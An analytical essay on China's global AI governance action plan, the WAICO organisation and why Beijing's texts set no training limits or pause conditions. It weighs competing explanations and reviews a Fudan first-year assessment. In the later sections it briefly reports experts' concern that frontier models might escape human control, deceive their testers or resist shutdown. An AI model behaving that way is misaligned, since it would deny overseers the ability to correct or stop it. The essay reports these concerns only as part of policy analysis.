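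Sceptics think the organization is mostly a vehicle for Chinese influence. In 2025, Outlook Business described the proposal as a test of whether Beijing could use its economic weight to gain lasting power over the rules of AI. Geopolitechs expected WAICO to represent China and its partners abroad, which fits this view. China proposed the organization, hosts it and has by far the strongest AI industry among its members. Countries that train their engineers through WAICO may well adopt Chinese models and standards, which would help Chinese companies sell to them.

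The sceptics are probably right about what WAICO will do in its first years, since Chinese officials themselves describe training, technology and industrial cooperation much more concretely than safety. The aid can still be sincere and useful. A country that needs computing power and engineers could benefit a great deal from an organization that also increases China's influence, and officials who learn to test models could later take part in a serious safety regime.

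The UN's membership is better suited to negotiating a limit, because the United States and China both belong to the General Assembly. But the resolution gives neither of its AI bodies power over developers, and President Trump rejected global AI rules as recently as November 2026. China could support a limit in Geneva or New York knowing that the United States would probably block it. A vague statement of support there would therefore reveal less about Beijing's intentions than a detailed offer that included a number and an inspection procedure.

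### Point 13 and exchanges outside government

Companies and researchers can begin some of this work before governments agree. Point 13 encourages AI companies from different countries to share experience and cooperate on safety in particular fields. It also encourages research institutes and international forums to set up places where developers, scientists and officials can meet regularly.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which predates the action plan, shows what such exchanges can and cannot achieve. It is a network of existing institutions that gives foreign safety institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to. Because it lacked staff and money in 2025, it was better suited to representing Chinese experts abroad than to testing models.

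The association's founding document nevertheless calls for early warning thresholds, which is more specific than anything in Points 11 or 13. Technical exchanges could help to set numerical thresholds. Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses British evaluation software, so Chinese and British researchers could run the same test on the same model and discuss what score should cause alarm. An agreed threshold would give governments something definite to negotiate over in New York in 2027. Neither the association nor its British and American counterparts have the power to make their own countries' developers stop at that threshold.

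## Competing explanations for the missing limits

There is no public record of the drafting, so any explanation of the missing limits has to rest on the plan's text, later documents and what Chinese officials have said and done since. At least six explanations are plausible. Declarations of this kind may not be the place for limits, or China may have been writing for developing countries that mainly want access to AI. Beijing may put development first, or prefer to restrain AI through its own rules and standards. It may fear that a limit would make its shortage of advanced chips permanent. Finally, the Chinese experts who worry about catastrophe may have had too little influence.

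Several of these could be true at once. The best way to tell them apart is by what each predicts about later documents.

### The form of the text and its audience

Comparable declarations, from Bletchley to Paris, lack limits too. Yao et al., the Fudan University researchers who assessed the plan's first year, suggest this is because a single demanding set of global rules is unlikely to be feasible soon, and they advise governments to look for a "maximum common denominator" instead. If they are right, later conference texts should also lack limits, as the 2026 Chair's Statement does. But this would be expected whether Beijing favoured limits or opposed them, so it is weak evidence of Beijing's own position. Convention also can't explain why the drafters left out human control, since other diplomatic texts include it.

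The plan's intended audience may also help explain the missing limits. Liu describes the plan as a shift from "technology-centric to development-centric" governance, and Points 4, 11 and 12 promise help to developing countries. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees a commercial side to this. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she describes WAICO, the new Shanghai organization, as partly a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI technology.

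There is good evidence that governments want what the plan offers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its July 2026 session in Geneva. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026).

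If China was courting these governments, its later texts should also lead with access, and they mostly do. At the 2026 conference, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

However, wanting access to AI is no reason to oppose a limit on frontier training. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would not affect a government without a large data centre, except perhaps by delaying its access to better models. The 2026 Chair's Statement also restored a reference to human control and included a request for prudence from leading companies. Eight more countries joined WAICO two weeks later, so the stronger safety language evidently didn't deter them. The wish to please developing countries therefore explains the plan's emphasis on access much better than it explains the absence of limits.

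### Development first

Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". AI Frontiers likewise finds that China puts development and economic growth ahead of frontier safety. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes a group of "accelerationist" advisers who see AI as a solution to the country's economic problems. One bank economist expects AI to partly offset the effects of an ageing population. A government that thinks this way would probably reject a slowdown even when its main competitors propose one.

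Something close to that happened in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

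Guo took a softer line the next day when asked again about the calls to slow down. He said that AI's speed made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He did not endorse a slower pace on either day.

A country can put development first without opposing every limit, though. Wu reads the plan as a programme for deploying AI widely, in which practical use matters more than frontier breakthroughs. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee, similarly described China's national programmes as aimed at putting AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government. A country with those aims would lose fairly little from a ceiling on the largest training runs, because its factories and hospitals could keep using existing models.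 It would have a strong reason to resist a ceiling only if it also wanted to lead at the frontier.

### Restraint through domestic rules

In his second answer, Guo also pointed to China's own laws, policies and ethics rules, and to version 3.0 of TC260's framework, released the day before. This suggests Beijing sees restraint as a job for domestic regulators. Sheehan and Singer think Chinese policymakers are betting on technical standards and model evaluations, which are easier to revise than laws and burden companies less.

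Yao Xu, who led the Fudan team, argued in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026) that governance cannot bind changing innovation with "fixed, unchanging rules", which is a reason to avoid fixed limits anywhere. The European compute threshold shows that the problem is real, since ordinary models are starting to pass it. The objection is weaker against a pause condition, because governments could revise the test as models changed.

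If China pursues restraint through domestic rules, those rules should become stricter while the conference texts stay vague. Some evidence supports this. TC260 took only four months to turn version 1.0 of its framework into a draft map of the standards needed to implement it. Version 2.0 suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Schaefer expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release.

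But the domestic system contains very little of what the plan lacks. A circuit breaker stops a system that is already running but does not prevent anyone from building it. Sheehan and Singer find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules. Hajdari (2026) writes in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that the checks before release also don't cover later changes to a model.

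Domestic rules also can't restrain American companies. China's state security minister has called those companies' models a serious danger to China's infrastructure. If Beijing wanted limits on them, it would need an international agreement.

### A limit that would lock in a disadvantage

Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would see any agreement limiting its AI capabilities as a form of arms control. McGuire led US-China AI policy on the National Security Council under President Biden. He cites Chinese military strategists who regard arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages.

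Some Chinese observers hold much the same view of Washington. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that they believe the United States seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and uses pressure when its lead is large. A commentary on the website of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance describes Biden-era export controls as an effort to control what determines "the ceiling on capability". People who already see American policy this way could regard a capability cap as another form of export control.

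The United States has a large lead over China in computing power. It has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%, according to UN figures that Tanner and colleagues cite.

If this explanation is right, Chinese officials would be expected to link safety with access to technology, and they have done so more than once. At the 2024 US-China talks on AI in Geneva, the American side wanted to discuss dangerous uses of AI, while the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. McGuire and Geopolitechs both give this account, although they write from different sides. In July 2026, according to China's State Council (2026), Xi called under the same heading for human control of AI and for countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept".

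McGuire has an interest in this explanation because it supports his case for tighter export controls. He also thinks that if the gap were wide and growing, Beijing would probably welcome talks that put even modest limits on American capabilities. A shortage of chips therefore gives a government reason to refuse limits only if it expects to catch up.

Chinese leaders have grounds for expecting that. Geopolitechs cites 2026 estimates that the best Chinese models are roughly seven or eight months behind the American ones. Even with equal chips, inspection would remain a problem. Some Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations could be used to gather intelligence on Chinese companies, and Beijing would probably refuse to let foreigners examine a model's weights and code.

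### Experts without enough influence

The China AI Safety and Development Association called for early warning thresholds in its founding document, but the plan, published five months later, included none. The association's leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. But the association had little capacity of its own, and AI Frontiers notes that many observers had instead expected a body to supervise AI safety inside China.

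Yao et al. report that many speakers at the July 2025 conference where the plan was released warned that risks could rise abruptly once models passed certain levels of capability. Some scientists there thought that frontier models might try to escape human control. The plan contains neither warning.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests why such warnings may have had little effect. She told DigiChina that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of large general-purpose models as a distant concern while their own models lagged behind, and took it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. If she is right, official texts should contain stronger warnings as Chinese models improve, and to some extent they have. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in the same forum that Xi used the Chinese word for loss of control (失控) in his July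 2026 speech. It was his first known reference to that risk specifically in AI, and the English version that MIRI quotes translates it as "loss of control".

The plan would read the same whether nobody listened to the experts or leaders heard and overruled them. Fu and Xue in particular are hardly outsiders. Almost a year later, when the risks were much better known, the 2026 Chair's Statement still had no thresholds, which suggests that lack of attention was not the only obstacle.

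### Which explanations fit together

The explanation based on diplomatic convention is compatible with all the others because it requires no assumption about what Beijing wants. A focus on development also fits well with an appeal to developing countries.

The chip explanation and the one about experts compete more directly. Under the first, Chinese leaders understood what limits would mean and rejected them for strategic reasons, while under the second, the people who would have proposed limits never had a real chance to persuade them. If the first is right, leaders' objections might weaken if China had more chips, but if the second is right, a frightening accident or better access for scientists might get leaders to pay attention.

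There is also tension between putting development first and leaving restraint to domestic rules, since a government that did the latter would need strict limits at home. Future events could help to separate these accounts:

| Event | Would support | Would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing offers to accept a training ceiling in return for chips | Chip disadvantage | Development first |
| Chinese models draw level and Beijing still refuses limits | Development first | Chip disadvantage |
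| Chinese law caps dangerous capabilities while conference texts stay vague | Domestic rules | Development first |
| A later conference statement adopts warning thresholds | Lack of expert influence | Diplomatic convention |

Convention and the priority on development probably explain most of the missing limits. The evidence for both is public, and neither explanation requires a hidden motive. China's disadvantage in chips may also help explain why the plan sets no compute limit, but the evidence for this comes from relations with Washington rather than from the plan. Experts' lack of influence may explain the missing warnings better than the missing limits.

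### The hopeful reading and the sceptical one

People who want an international agreement to slow AI tend to read China's statements hopefully. MIRI's memo, updated in October 2026, argues that China has consistently signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to engage on global AI governance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, David Krueger, the keynote speaker at protests for an AI pause, says he concentrates on America because China "has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating".

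MIRI's strongest quotation comes from July 2023, two years before the plan, when Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, addressed the Security Council. He said that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and wanted to ensure that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". His statement is much closer to a pause condition than anything in the plan, though he asked for the ability to stop AI and did not specify when anyone would have to use it.

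The memo collects encouraging statements, so it gives only one side of the record. It leaves out Guo's remark about fear-mongering, which he made a month before the update. It also quotes people who do not speak for the government, such as the scientist Zeng Yi, who signed a 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments.

Sceptics look more at what China builds and promotes. Wu says the plan treats digital infrastructure as a tool of diplomacy, and finds that its promises of inclusion "lack operational substance". Hajdari reported in July 2026 that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. McGuire goes further and doubts that China would keep an agreement it signed.

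US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the sceptical view bluntly on 8 September 2026, when he said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress (2026), a US think tank, quotes him but argues that it would be more foolish not to test whether China is open to an agreement. Testing is sensible because the hopeful statements are too vague to count as an offer, and a refusal to slow down unilaterally would not show how Beijing would answer a proposal that bound both countries.

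The two readings are also partly compatible. A government can want common safety rules and still hope that those rules, and the organization that spreads them, will help its companies sell abroad. The readings differ mainly on whether Beijing would accept a rule that slowed its own developers.

### How much "widely recognized safety governance framework" can bear

MIRI takes one phrase from the action plan, its call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the phrase ends the first sentence of Point 10. That sentence calls for timely risk assessment and "targeted prevention and response measures", which together are supposed to establish the framework. The rest of the point suggests the framework might include tiers, tests, data security and traceability, none of which requires a limit.

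MIRI presents the phrase as a renewal of the 2023 Initiative. But the passage it quotes from the Initiative supports UN discussions on creating an international institution to govern AI. Unlike a framework, which may be only a document, an institution could in principle make and enforce rules.

Similar phrases are common in Chinese texts about AI. Li Qiang called for a global framework with "broad consensus" when he opened the 2025 conference. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) uses "widely accepted global frameworks" to describe the aims of a new research centre. Zeng and colleagues write of "widely accepted governance frameworks and standards" in their preface. The phrase therefore looks like stock language and was probably not a special signal in the plan.

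Documents that use this language differ widely in how strictly they would limit AI. The China AI Safety and Development Association called for both "an inclusive global AI safety governance framework" and warning thresholds in the same text. Zeng and colleagues also recommended ways to suspend dangerous research. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has almost the same name as the framework the plan calls for, but it is non-binding guidance.

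The phrase supports the modest conclusion that Beijing wants international rules on AI safety and wants to help write them. This matters because the American president rejects global rules altogether. But the phrase can't show that Beijing would accept a cap, a compute limit or a pause.

### Fudan's assessment of the first year

Yao et al. published the most detailed Chinese assessment of the plan's first year in July 2026, for a forum at the World AI Conference. Their institution, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, was launched at the same July 2025 ceremony as the action plan, so they are not independent judges of it.

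They conclude that China has made "positive progress" in turning AI into an international public good. Most of the evidence concerns access and use:

- Alibaba had published more than 400 Qwen models by February 2026, and these had passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face.
- A team in Uganda used one of the models to build a system that covers 31 Ugandan languages.
- By April 2026 seven countries had installed Mazu, a Chinese early warning system for weather and other natural hazards.
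- A workshop in Shanghai trained 38 people from 21 countries.

These achievements are useful, but it is hard to know how many resulted from the plan. Alibaba had commercial reasons to publish its models. Yao et al. also count a UN resolution on capacity building that the General Assembly adopted at its 78th session, which ended well before the plan existed. They concede that the effectiveness of some projects "will need to be tested through continued operation".

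The closest match to Point 10 is a planned China-ASEAN AI Safety Network, which would cover safety assessment, early warning of risks from models, and emergency coordination. So far ministers have agreed only to promote its launch. The list of progress contains no limit on building or releasing AI.

The assessment has a similar balance to the plan. About a quarter of its 83 numbered pages deal with security risks, and nearly half with cooperation between rich and developing countries and China's part in it. Yao et al. find that development has become the central theme of national AI policies since 2025, while security issues have "relatively weakened in emphasis". They mostly attribute this to Western governments, and cite Britain and the United States renaming their AI safety institutes. But they also want China to place development "at the center" of AI governance and to keep security concerns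 from dominating it.

Their pages on risk are nevertheless far more explicit than the plan. They discuss models that deceive their testers or resist shutdown, and AI that could help extremists design pathogens. They also call for "clear red lines" on security issues, and say these lines should be non-negotiable where human survival and strategic stability are at stake. Governments would jointly define unacceptable risks, including systemic failures of highly autonomous systems, mistakes by autonomous weapons, and AI attacks on power grids, financial systems and space systems. Humans would keep the power to override AI in extreme situations.

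These red lines describe disasters to avoid but don't include a test result that would oblige a developer to stop before one happens. Yao et al. are also wary of acting too early. They describe a dilemma in which governments may miss the arrival of human-level AI and regulate too late, or wrongly believe it has arrived and hold back innovation needlessly.

They propose strict rules for threats to survival and flexible ones for innovation. Training a more capable frontier model could count as either, and they do not say which rules should apply.
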